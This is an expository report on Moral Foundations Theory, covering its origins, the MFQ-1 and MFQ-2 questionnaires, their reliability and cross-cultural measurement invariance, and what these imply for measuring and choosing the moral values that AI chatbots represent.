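# Moral Foundations Theory and the question of whose values an AI system should represent

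## The question of whose values, and what the theory says

Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) is a social psychology theory about where moral judgements come from and why people disagree about them. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed it from 2004 onwards. They propose that people are born ready to learn several separate kinds of moral concern, and that each culture develops some of these more than others. The standard version of the theory lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists have used the theory mainly to compare cultures and political groups. More recently, researchers have given its tests to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, to see whose moral judgements the models' answers resemble. A few have also used the theory to choose whose judgements the answers should resemble.

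Suppose a student tells a chatbot that her younger sister has dropped out of university, sleeps badly, has almost stopped eating, and has made her promise to tell nobody. Their father, who pays the fees, has now asked the student directly how her sister is, and she wants to know what to say. Care for the sister is a reason to get her to a doctor, even if that breaks the promise. Loyalty is a reason to keep the secret, and respect for a parent's authority is a reason to answer the father honestly. The chatbot can suggest a compromise, such as giving the sister a week to speak up herself, but then it has to say what the student should do if she doesn't. It can also decline to advise and tell the student that only she can decide, but that treats the matter as one of personal choice, which many families would not accept. Any answer favours some people's values over others'.

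### What "representing values" can mean

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the values people want them to act on. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), for which a team at Google Research annotated 94 papers, criticizes researchers for often not specifying what they mean by human values. The student's request shows at least three things that "representing" someone's values could mean.

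An AI system's default judgements are the ones it gives when it knows nothing about the person asking. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) measured these with 116 short moral scenes that an earlier survey had put to a nationally representative sample of Americans. Most of the models gave more weight to care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and purity, than the Americans did. One possible cause, going by *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), is mostly English training text, which can skew models towards the values of WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), the ones psychologists have studied most.

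A system may also be able to answer from a user's own standpoint. Suppose the student adds that in her family, a father's direct question must be answered honestly. Can the chatbot reason from that rule, accurately and without caricature, about how to tell him and how to protect her sister afterwards?

Another question is how much weight a system should give to different people's claims when they conflict. The company behind the chatbot has to choose a default for millions of users, and somebody has to decide whether the view of a Hindu priest in Bhubaneswar counts as much as that of a programmer in San Francisco.

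A chatbot could lean towards care and fairness by default and still advise a traditional family well on the family's terms. It could also imitate any standpoint on request even if its makers consulted nobody outside the company about its defaults. So when a model is tested without information about the user, its score is evidence about its default judgements, but only weak evidence about how well it advises particular users, which standpoints it can imitate, or whom its makers consulted.

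### From one principle to several foundations

MFT began as a reply to Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the late 1960s and held that morality has a single principle, justice. Kohlberg studied how people reasoned about dilemmas, the best known of which asks whether a man named Heinz should break into a druggist's shop for a drug that may save his dying wife. On Kohlberg's account, children start by judging acts by the consequences for themselves. With practice at seeing things from other people's perspectives, they progress through six stages towards an impartial understanding of fairness. Loyalty to the group and respect for authority appear at stage four, as something to grow out of. At the top two stages, a person honours them only so far as they promote justice, so the student's father would be owed an answer only if justice required it.

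Carol Gilligan argued against Kohlberg in 1982 that the morality of girls and women develops along two paths, an ethic of justice and an ethic of care, and that care does not reduce to justice. Kohlberg eventually agreed, and developmental psychologists have mostly accepted both ethics. Both, though, concern how individuals treat other individuals. Elliot Turiel's widely cited definition limited the moral domain to justice, rights and welfare, and classed rules about worship or group membership as mere social conventions.

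The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this covered only the part of morality that secular Western societies have elaborated most. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) recounts from his fieldwork that Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, even if no one's rights or welfare are at stake. Shweder distinguished an ethic of autonomy (harm, rights, justice), an ethic of community (duty, respect, loyalty) and an ethic of divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). Alan Fiske, another anthropologist, proposed four "relational models" that people use both to run their relationships and to judge them: communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing.

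Haidt had worked with Shweder and Fiske and wanted to combine their lists, but the lists did not merge because Shweder had sorted the ways people talk about morals and Fiske the ways they relate to each other. This account comes from *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), in which Graham, Haidt and colleagues give the history of their own theory, and Kohlberg might have told it differently.

*Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) compares morality to taste. The tongue has five kinds of taste receptor, which together with smell produce a great variety of flavours. The mind may similarly have a few kinds of social receptor, on which cultures have built very different moralities, much as they have built different cuisines for the same tongue. To find candidates, Haidt and Joseph took five works: two on what human societies share, two on how they vary, and one on the building blocks of morality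 in other primates. They listed the situations that each author described people or chimpanzees as clearly approving or disapproving of, and counted how many works included each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Purity did not, and Haidt and Joseph argued for it separately, from the attention that Judaism, Hinduism, Islam and many traditional societies pay to food, sex, menstruation and corpses.

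Five works are a small sample, and Haidt had worked with people who wrote two of them. The count was a reasonable way to find candidates, but it was weak evidence for them. It also produced four "modules" rather than the familiar five, although the 2013 and 2023 accounts both credit the 2004 essay with five. The essay lists loyalty as one of the virtues under hierarchy and mentions an "ingroup" module only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth.

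The table follows the 2013 version, with "purity" for the foundation that Graham and colleagues there call sanctity.

| Foundation | Adaptive challenge | Original trigger | Current trigger | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and rearing children | Suffering or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
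| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Threat or challenge to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Forging useful relationships within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behaviour outside the norm | Disgust |

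An original trigger is what a foundation evolved to detect, and a current trigger is anything that sets it off today. The fairness foundation evolved long before vending machines existed, but a machine that keeps people's money without giving them a drink annoys them much as a cheat does. The gap between original and current triggers is most troubling for purity, where a defence against infection now affects how people react to foreigners and to other people's sex lives.

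### The four claims

Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and accept that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one of them fell.

Nativism is the claim that the moral mind has an innate first draft, where "innate" means organized before experience but open to later revision. The model case is an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys with no prior fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting in fright to a plastic snake. After a single viewing, they feared it too. A video of an adult frightened by plastic flowers had no such effect. Evolution had prepared the monkeys to learn a fear of snakes but not of flowers. Graham and colleagues think that children are likewise quick to learn revenge and slow to learn love of their enemies. That may well be right, but the experiment was about fear, and applying it to moral concerns is an analogy.

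Cultural learning shapes how an innate moral foundation develops. Two girls can start with the same authority foundation and grow up to treat authority differently. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she bows without thinking when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household gets no such practice. She may grow up with anti-authoritarian values and still find it hard to call some elderly people by their first names. The word "foundation" comes from a comparison with building. If a hundred sites around the world had the same five stone platforms, one society might build a temple on a single platform and let the others decay, while another might build a palace across all five. Nobody could work out the number of platforms from a photograph of one site.

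Intuitionism concerns the order of events in a moral judgement. It comes from the earlier social intuitionist model, which Haidt (2001) set out in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. A moral intuition is a judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning usually comes later, as a search for arguments to support that judgement. When these arguments persuade other people, they do so by triggering new intuitions in them. People are also influenced simply by knowing that their friends have condemned something. Haidt allows two other routes and expects both to be rare. A person may reason to a conclusion that goes against a weak intuition, or may imagine someone else's position and so form a competing intuition.

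The best-known evidence is a story about two adult siblings who have sex once, with contraception, in secret and without regret. Most people immediately call it wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and many end by saying that they just know it is wrong. In a study by Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, Americans and Brazilians judged offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Their expected discomfort at witnessing an act predicted their verdict better than their claims about harm did.

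Taboo cases like these favour the model, which Haidt offered as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's account rather than as an established fact. Much of the support for it came from research on other kinds of judgement. In the model, reasoning also plays a larger role when intuitions conflict, as they do for the student with the unhappy sister.

The remaining claim, pluralism, is that ancestral life posed many recurrent social problems and that natural selection dealt with them separately, producing several moral foundations rather than the single principle Kohlberg saw. The theory leaves the number of foundations open, and the particular list is not among its four claims, so psychologists could drop or split a foundation without refuting the theory. Such a change could still undermine a researcher's scores for an AI model on five foundations, because those scores depend on the list.

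### Liberals, conservatives and the two groups of foundations

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, sorted the five moral foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups together through duties and self-control. Both groups restrain selfishness, the first by teaching respect for other people's rights and the second by tying people into roles. Graham, Haidt and Nosek hypothesized that American liberals build their morality mainly on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives use all five more evenly.

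Four studies tested it. In one, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral decisions, such as whether someone had been denied their rights. In another, 2,212 Americans completed a similar rating task and also said how much they agreed with concrete moral statements. A third study, on "taboo trade-offs", asked volunteers on a different site how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog in the head or renounce their citizenship. The options ranged from nothing to a million dollars, followed by "never for any amount", and the analysis covered 6,619 volunteers.

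The next table gives the effect of political identity on each foundation in the two larger studies. The effects are standardized, so +0.50 would mean that someone one standard deviation more conservative scores half a standard deviation higher, after controlling for age, gender and education. The study of 2,212 also controlled for income, and the trade-off study also controlled for religious attendance.

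| Foundation | Rated relevance | Agreement with moral statements | Price for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
| Loyalty | +0.11 | +0.67 | +0.42 |
| Authority | +0.39 | +0.62 | +0.31 |
| Purity | +0.38 | +0.57 | +0.11 |

Conservatives scored higher on the binding foundations by every measure. The evidence for the individualizing half of the hypothesis was weaker, because conservatives were also very slightly more reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness for money. Graham and colleagues suggest that conservatives generally dislike trading off moral rules at all, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

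The fourth study compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, the most liberal American denomination, with 34 from Southern Baptist ones. The researchers counted words from a dictionary of 295 words and word stems. Authority words made up 0.98 per cent of the Baptist text and 0.46 per cent of the Unitarian. Contrary to the hypothesis, loyalty words were less common in the Baptist text, at 0.22 per cent against 0.52 per cent. Raters who did not know where the passages came from then read the most telling words in context, and found that Unitarian preachers often used words like "group" and "individual" to reject group solidarity. After correction for this, the loyalty result reversed and fitted the hypothesis. Counting words without reading them in context can therefore misrepresent the moral values in a text, whether a preacher or a chatbot produced it.

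Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the averages do not describe Americans in general, because participants chose to visit the websites. But the broad pattern has held up in questionnaires. Atari and colleagues cite several replications, and *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* restates the pattern for a newer list of six foundations, except that liberals and conservatives both value proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions.

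Two years before the four studies, Haidt and Graham (2007) drew the contrast more sharply in *When morality opposes justice*, writing that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and one fifth of it for conservatives. These fractions come from counting foundations, since justice is one of the two assigned to liberals and one of the five assigned to conservatives. The later data support the contrast less neatly. Liberals did not on average rate the binding concerns as irrelevant, and people across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant. The groups differ in degree, most clearly at the political extremes. The difference also does not match the divide between left and right everywhere. Socialist movements have often put the group before the individual, and libertarians on the right asked for the least money to violate any foundation.

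Even a difference of degree matters for chatbots. A moral profile is the set of scores that a person, a group or an AI model gets on a moral foundations test. An American liberal's profile has high scores on care and fairness and low scores on the other foundations, so a model with that profile resembles one side of a political dispute, whether or not the company intended it.

### From intuitions to an alignment target

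An alignment target is the set of values or principles an AI system is meant to follow. Getting one from MFT takes five steps.

1. Sort moral intuitions into a list of kinds.
2. Measure how strongly people hold each kind, in a way that allows comparison between groups.
3. Measure the AI system on the same scale.
4. Decide which intuitions should count, and whose.
5. Adjust the system until its answers fit the decision.

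A researcher who only wants to know how a model's judgements compare with those of Americans can stop after the third step. The work up to that point describes what people value. Deciding which values should count is a normative question, and the psychologists who developed MFT present it as a descriptive theory only. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) treats that decision as a search for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Errors in early steps also carry through to later ones. If the list lacks a concern that matters a great deal to some community, surveys based on it will miss that concern, and the engineers at the last step will not know that anything is missing.

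One objection to every step is that no list of moral intuitions is fixed enough to build on. "Fixed" can mean at least five things here. The division is this report's own, since the literature tends not to distinguish these senses.

A list of moral foundations could be fixed in five senses. Psychologists could agree on how many foundations there are. The foundations could be innate, meaning that the readiness to learn each concern precedes experience. People everywhere could have the same foundations, even if they weigh them differently. A person's profile could be roughly the same at fifty as at twenty. Finally, the foundations could withstand moral criticism, meaning that people who thought hard about an intuition would still want to be guided by it.

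Evidence for one of these steps is seldom evidence for another. People learn their first language and keep it for life, so a moral profile could be stable without being innate. If nativism is right, the Hindu and the American girl start with the same first draft and end up with different moralities. The number of foundations can also change without any change in people's intuitions, as it did when Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality in 2023. Some uses of the theory depend on only some of the steps. A company that wants to compare its chatbot with users in twenty countries needs a list that holds across cultures and does not shift from year to year, but it doesn't need to know whether the concerns come from evolution or upbringing.

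It is hardest to show from psychology that a moral concern should withstand moral criticism, because a concern could pass every other test and still be one that people ought to overrule. Haidt and Joseph themselves write, for example, that adults can teach children racism by arousing disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating, and that Hitler used both against the Jews.

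## How moral foundations are measured, and whether groups can be compared

Psychologists measure moral foundations by having people rate statements or short scenes and averaging the ratings for each foundation. They also need to show that the statements for one foundation measure the same thing, and that people in Cairo and Dublin understand them the same way, which is harder. If people in the two cities understand the statements differently, researchers can't tell from the scores whether a chatbot's moral judgements are closer to Egyptian or Irish ones.

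### From answers to a moral profile

Graham and colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) in 2011. It has 30 scored items in two parts, with six items for each of the five foundations. In the relevance part, respondents rate 15 considerations from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant), based on how much each matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness consideration is "whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the judgements part, they rate their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 5. One purity statement is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

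A person's score on a foundation is the mean of the six ratings. Someone who answers 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 to the fairness items scores 4.0. The scores on the five foundations make up the person's moral profile. A short form has 20 items, four per foundation.

The relevance part fits awkwardly with the theory, because if moral judgements come from quick intuitions, people may not know which considerations influence them. The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, avoid this problem by asking respondents to rate how wrong an act is. Each vignette is a short scene in which somebody violates a foundation. An invented example for loyalty is a footballer telling a reporter that he hopes his own national team loses. However, reactions also depend on the details of the scene, and a scene that is vivid to Americans may mean little to people elsewhere.

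Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, MFQ-2, in 2023. It has no relevance part. Respondents read 36 statements and rate how well each one describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations, each with six statements.

| Foundation | Sample statement from MFQ-2 |
|---|---|
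| Care | Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue. |
| Equality | Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. |
| Proportionality | I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money. |
| Loyalty | It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country. |
| Authority | I think obedience to parents is an important virtue. |
| Purity | I believe chastity is an important virtue. |

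### Reliability and factor structure

Cronbach's alpha is a measure of internal consistency, meaning how far people who agree with one item on a scale also agree with the others. In its standardized form it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.72, just above the usual minimum of 0.70, while four such items give 0.63. A scale can therefore have a higher alpha just because it has more items, or because its items repeat each other. All six equality statements in MFQ-2 concern money, resources or rewards, and three of them are close to paraphrases of each other. This repetition helps raise alpha, but the scale leaves out equal treatment by the courts and an equal say in decisions, which many people would also count as equality.

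Alpha cannot show whether loyalty and authority are two things or one. For that, psychologists use factor analysis, which explains the correlations between answers by a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors. It treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

An item's loading is how strongly the answer rises with the factor. Its intercept is the expected answer from someone at the average level of the factor, if that average is set to zero. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher uses the data to find which items go together. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor, then checks how well that model reproduces the observed correlations.

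The usual check is the comparative fit index (CFI). It compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which no item is related to any other:

CFI = 1 − (excess misfit of the model ÷ excess misfit of the baseline)

"Excess misfit" here is the chi-squared statistic minus its degrees of freedom. The CFI ranges from 0, for a model that fits no better than the baseline, to 1, for a perfect fit. By convention, psychologists accept a value above 0.90 and call one above 0.95 good.

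### Measurement invariance

Even if a model fits well in two countries, their average scores may not be comparable. Comparing averages requires measurement invariance, which means that the test works the same way in both groups. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, describe increasingly strict levels of invariance, three of which matter most here.

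- Configural invariance means that the same items group together in both countries. If the loyalty items split into two factors in one of them, there is no single loyalty score to compare.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are equal as well, so a given increase in loyalty raises each answer by the same amount. Researchers can then compare how strongly loyalty goes with, say, religious belief in each country.
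- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are also equal. Two equally loyal people then give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in, and researchers can compare the countries' average scores.

Suppose people in countries A and B are equally loyal. They answer six loyalty items on a scale from 1 to 5, and both countries average 3.0 on five of them. The sixth is "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." People in A think of an invasion and average 3.0, while people in B, where a former dictator sent conscripts to fire on protesters, think of conscription and average 1.8. Country A's loyalty score is 3.0, but B's is (5 × 3.0 + 1.8) ÷ 6 = 2.8, only because people in B read one item differently.

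More loyal people in B may still agree with that item more than less loyal people there do. Then the loading is the same in both countries, and only scalar invariance fails. If loyalty did not affect answers to the item in B, the loading there would be zero and metric invariance would fail too.

Researchers test for invariance by forcing first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across groups, and checking how much worse the model fits each time. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) uses a common rule that allows CFI to fall by up to 0.01 at each step.

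### The failures of MFQ-1

MFQ-1 scores correlate with other traits much as the theory predicts. People with high care scores tend to be more empathetic, and people with high purity scores are more easily disgusted and attend religious services more often. The evidence for the questionnaire's five-factor structure is weaker. In Graham and colleagues' own analysis, a five-factor model fitted better than models with one or two factors, and researchers in several other countries found the same. But Atari and colleagues, who include two of the theory's founders, concede that the five-factor model's fit in these studies was well below the usual thresholds.

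Davis and colleagues (2016) compared Black and White Americans and found metric but not scalar invariance, according to the lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*. Researchers could therefore compare how the foundations relate to other traits in the two groups, but not the groups' averages. Davis and colleagues suspected that some items partly measure religiosity or racial identity. One purity item, for example, is about whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. An atheist can rate this item as irrelevant even if they consider many things degrading.

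In Iran, MFQ-1 failed at the more basic configural level. Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) found that its items did not group into the same factors among Iranians as among Americans. They also had difficulty translating some items into Persian, such as the statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. In the United Kingdom, Harper and Rhodes (2021) could not recover the five factors and suggested that two, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers.

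The short form has done no better. Iurino and Saucier (2020) failed to reproduce its five factors across 27 countries, according to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* (De Buck and Pauwels, 2023). De Buck and Pauwels gave a Dutch translation to 1,496 students in Ghent and got alphas between 0.41 and 0.53. These alphas are low only partly because the scales are short. The care scale's alpha of 0.47 implies an average correlation of about 0.18 between its four items, and six items with that correlation would still have an alpha of only 0.57. The five-factor model produced no solution because the fairness and purity factors were too highly correlated, and the best alternative had a CFI of 0.72. Belgium is a clear example of a WEIRD country, so cultural distance from the United States cannot be the whole problem.

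The same students also said how much money they would want for violating each foundation, as participants did in the 2009 trade-off study. A five-factor model fitted their answers acceptably, with a CFI of 0.94, but a one-factor model already reached 0.90. Corresponding scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.32 to 0.50, even after correction for measurement error, so a person's moral profile depends a good deal on which test they take.

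The best result in favour of MFQ-1 comes from *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019), which analysed short-form answers from 30 societies. A five-factor model fitted well in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples, and better than a two-factor model. However, the loadings differed between the samples, so the model showed configural invariance but not metric invariance.

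This is hard to reconcile with the failure in 27 countries. One possible reason for the difference is that Doğruyol and colleagues pooled countries into two large groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, which can hide a country where the items group differently. Atari and colleagues also object to this division because societies are WEIRD to different degrees. But even if the five factors hold in all 30 societies, unequal loadings rule out comparing the societies' averages.

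Some of the trouble comes from which groups the items mention. Harper and Rhodes cite an experiment by Voelkel and Brandt (2019), who changed those groups and found that the relationship between loyalty and political ideology changed too. Conservatives score higher than liberals on questions about loyalty to one's country, but may not on questions about loyalty to some other group. If so, part of the difference between liberals and conservatives on loyalty comes from the choice of group.

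### How Atari and colleagues built MFQ-2

For MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues wrote new statements and tested them in more than one country from the start. They surveyed 8,672 people in 25 populations between August 2020 and September 2021.

| Study | People | Populations | Work on the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 840 | India, United States | 116 cut to 90 |
| 1b | 971 | India, United States, Iran | 90 cut to 71 |
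| 1c | 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | 71 cut to 50, including one new statement |
| 2 | 3,902 | 19 further nations | 50 cut to 36 |
| 3 | 1,410 | United States, India, Canada | Final 36 compared with MFQ-1 |

The Iranian sample had only 100 people because economic sanctions prevented the researchers from paying participants. For Studies 1c and 2, a survey company recruited about 205 people in each of the 19 nations to match national quotas.

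The researchers discarded statements that nearly everyone accepted or rejected, that fit poorly with the other statements for the same foundation, or that repeated another statement. This made the scales tidier but narrowed their coverage. The original pool in Atari and colleagues' supplement has four statements about loyalty to one's family and two about loyalty to friends. None of them is among the final six loyalty statements, which concern one's country, one's community and a sports team. The student who promised to keep her sister's secret may have a strong sense of loyalty that MFQ-2 would miss.

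For the final 36 statements, Atari and colleagues report an excellent CFI of 0.979, which they obtained by pooling all 19 nations and letting every statement load on every factor. The supplement reports a stricter test, in which each nation is analyzed separately and each statement loads only on its own foundation. In that test, the CFI ranged from 0.79 in Argentina to 0.91 in the United Arab Emirates, and only two nations reached 0.90. Eight nations reached 0.90 after Atari and colleagues allowed 21 pairs of statements within the same foundation to share some unexplained variation. Other fit measures were mostly acceptable, and 205 people is a small sample for a model of 36 statements. The six factors describe these countries tolerably well, but much less well than the pooled CFI suggests.

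Atari and colleagues used the alignment method to test invariance across 19 nations at once. The method looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and a few differ a lot, rather than forcing them all to be equal. Researchers usually accept a scale if no more than 25 per cent of them differ. The loadings were well within this limit, with no differences for five foundations and 2.6 per cent for purity, but the intercepts varied more.

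| Foundation | Cronbach's alpha across the 19 nations | Share of intercepts that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.80–0.90 | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.79–0.91 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.68–0.89 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.78–0.89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.72–0.87 | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.65–0.80 | 39.5% |

Purity failed the test, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing national averages on it. Its worst statement, that the human body "should be treated like a temple", is more closely related to the authority factor than to purity. The strongest purity statements are about chastity and virginity, so the factor is largely about sexual restraint. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of six statements in each of 19 nations. Loyalty passed with 28 intercepts that differed, and one more would have put it over the limit.

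In Study 3, participants completed both questionnaires and scales for traits such as empathy, disgust and religiosity. On average across 30 such scores, MFQ-2 explained 37 per cent of the variance and MFQ-1 explained 30 per cent. MFQ-2 kept a significant lead when the researchers left out the new proportionality scale. This is a real improvement, but it is weak evidence about other cultures, because 82 per cent of the participants were American. The outcomes were also questionnaire answers rather than behaviour, and some are close to the foundations in content. For example, a scale for proportionality would be expected to predict a scale for preferring merit.

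### Which foundations are central

Atari and colleagues also drew a network of the six foundations for each of the 19 nations. A line between two foundations represents the correlation that remains after controlling for the other four, and the most central foundation is the one whose lines have the greatest total weight. Authority was the most central in 14 nations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Care tended to be more central in less WEIRD societies.

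The researchers take this as evidence for pluralism, because no single foundation is central everywhere. But 14 out of 19 is a good deal of agreement, and in samples of about 205 people the order of the top two foundations could be due to chance. A central foundation is one whose score helps to predict the others, which isn't necessarily the one people consider most important. Kenyans, for example, rated care higher than authority (averages of 4.20 and 4.07), although authority was the most central foundation in their network.

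The networks are more informative about the division between individualizing and binding foundations. In a very large American sample that had taken MFQ-1, care and fairness formed one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with almost no links between the two. Americans who took MFQ-2 still showed two clusters, with proportionality in the binding one. But in 16 of the 19 other nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. In Ireland and New Zealand the foundations divided roughly as they did in the United States, while in Peru equality grouped with purity. A measure that subtracts binding scores from individualizing scores therefore suits Americans but may have no clear meaning for Egyptians or Mexicans.

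### Later tests of MFQ-2

According to Musa and colleagues, Zakharin and Bates (2023) tried to replicate MFQ-2 and found that loyalty had two parts, loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country. There were signs of this in the original data. In Atari and colleagues' factor analysis, the three statements that mention one's country had loadings of 0.70 to 0.83 on loyalty, while the three about teams and communities had loadings of 0.10 to 0.37. On a single loyalty scale, someone who is devoted to their village but distrusts the state gets a middling score, as does a patriot who cares little about their neighbours.

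Results from other countries are mixed. Musa and colleagues count Poland and Italy among the recent validations, but the Italian researchers did not find scalar invariance between men and women. The slides in *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* call the result of a Turkish study, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024), a partial replication. *The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) gives MFQ-2 alphas for 20 nations, but the figures for 19 of them are identical to those from 2023, so only the American sample of 449 people adds new evidence.

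Musa and colleagues published their plan for the German validation in March 2026, before collecting any data, which prevents them from adjusting their hypotheses to fit the answers. They intend to recruit about 1,200 people, look for the best model in one half of the sample and check it in the other half. One of the models has seven factors, with loyalty split in two. Their answer scale has seven points where the original has five, so the German averages won't be directly comparable with those of the 19 nations. They also include a puzzle to catch AI agents that fill in the survey in place of people. Without such checks, the data researchers use to compare a chatbot with the public could include answers from other chatbots.

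### Which comparisons the evidence permits

Comparisons between people within one population are the safest. A researcher can use MFQ-2 to find out whether New Zealanders who score high on authority are more conservative than those who score low. It also seems reasonable to compare the strength of that link in New Zealand and Nigeria, because MFQ-2's loadings hardly differed across the 19 nations. MFQ-1 does not generally support this second kind of comparison, because its loadings differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD samples.

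National averages need more care. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on measuring personality, including values and beliefs, across cultures. They found no instrument with full scalar invariance and caution against inferring differences in average levels. That is too strict as a rule for every difference, because large gaps are harder to explain by mistranslation or misreading. One oddly translated word could account for the gap between Belgium's average of 3.62 on loyalty and Argentina's 3.58. On purity, however, Egypt averaged 4.19 and Ireland 2.51. Misreading alone could produce that gap only if people misread at least three of the six statements badly enough to move their answers from one end of the scale to the other. Egyptians very probably endorse these purity statements more than the Irish do, even if the size of the difference is uncertain.

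Invariance tests can also miss differences in how readily people agree with statements in general. Every statement in MFQ-2 is worded so that agreement raises the score. If people in one country agree more readily, all their scores rise together, and in the model this looks the same as stronger moral concern. Egypt had the highest average of the 19 nations on five of the six foundations, including both equality and proportionality, and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may feel more strongly about nearly everything, or they may just be more willing to choose 5, and the Japanese more inclined to stay near the middle.

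One way to reduce this problem is to compare the gaps between each group's scores on different foundations, rather than the scores themselves. Ireland averaged 3.29 on loyalty and Japan 2.66, so the Irish look more loyal. But the Irish scored loyalty 0.72 below care, and the Japanese only 0.37 below, so loyalty counts for more in Japan relative to care. A company that adjusted its chatbot to the raw Japanese averages would make it less concerned about almost everything, which is surely not what Japanese users want.

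The case for comparing religions, or men and women, is weaker than the case for comparing nations. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45, and Atari and colleagues conclude that moral values differ more between religions than between nations. In their supplement, however, forcing the intercepts to be equal across the three groups lowered the CFI from 0.898 to 0.880, nearly twice the fall that the usual rule allows. They advise caution about these differences. For men and women, the CFI fell by 0.015, which is also over the limit.

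All these comparisons include only people who could complete an online survey in the language offered. The Belgian and Swiss samples answered in French, which is not the first language of most Belgians or most Swiss. People in small-scale societies, who live mainly among kin and produce their own food, are missing, and no one has shown that MFQ-2 works for them.

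## Several moral mechanisms or one judgement of harm

MFT questionnaires score each foundation separately, which makes most sense if care, purity and the other foundations are separate sources of moral judgement. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think they aren't separate. In their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act because it seems to harm someone, and people who disagree about purity or loyalty are disagreeing about who gets hurt. Haidt and his colleagues have contested this since the early 2010s. Much of the evidence on both sides concerns purity, the foundation that seems least related to harm.

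### How dyadic morality works

According to Gray and Schein, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how much negative feeling it arouses, and how harmful it seems. A man who spits in his own soup at a restaurant and then eats it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners. But he doesn't seem to hurt anyone, so people find his behaviour revolting rather than immoral.

In the theory, harm means that an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable "patient", whoever is on the receiving end. Agent and patient make up the "dyad". An earthquake does not count as harm in this sense because nobody intends it. People compare an act with this template quickly and without deliberation, much as they recognize a robin as a bird more readily than an ostrich. They condemn murder more than gossip because murder fits the template much better.

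The agent, the patient and the damage are all matters of perception, which varies between cultures. Shweder's Brahmins condemn a son for eating chicken soon after his father's death. Gray and Schein point out that the Brahmins see the father as a victim, although the case is a standard example of morality without one. They believe that the son's vegetarian diet purifies his father of "death pollution", and that eating chicken condemns his father's soul to suffer. To illustrate how much variety the template allows, Gray and Schein note that 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of act and 15 kinds of patient would give 1,500 possible kinds of harm.

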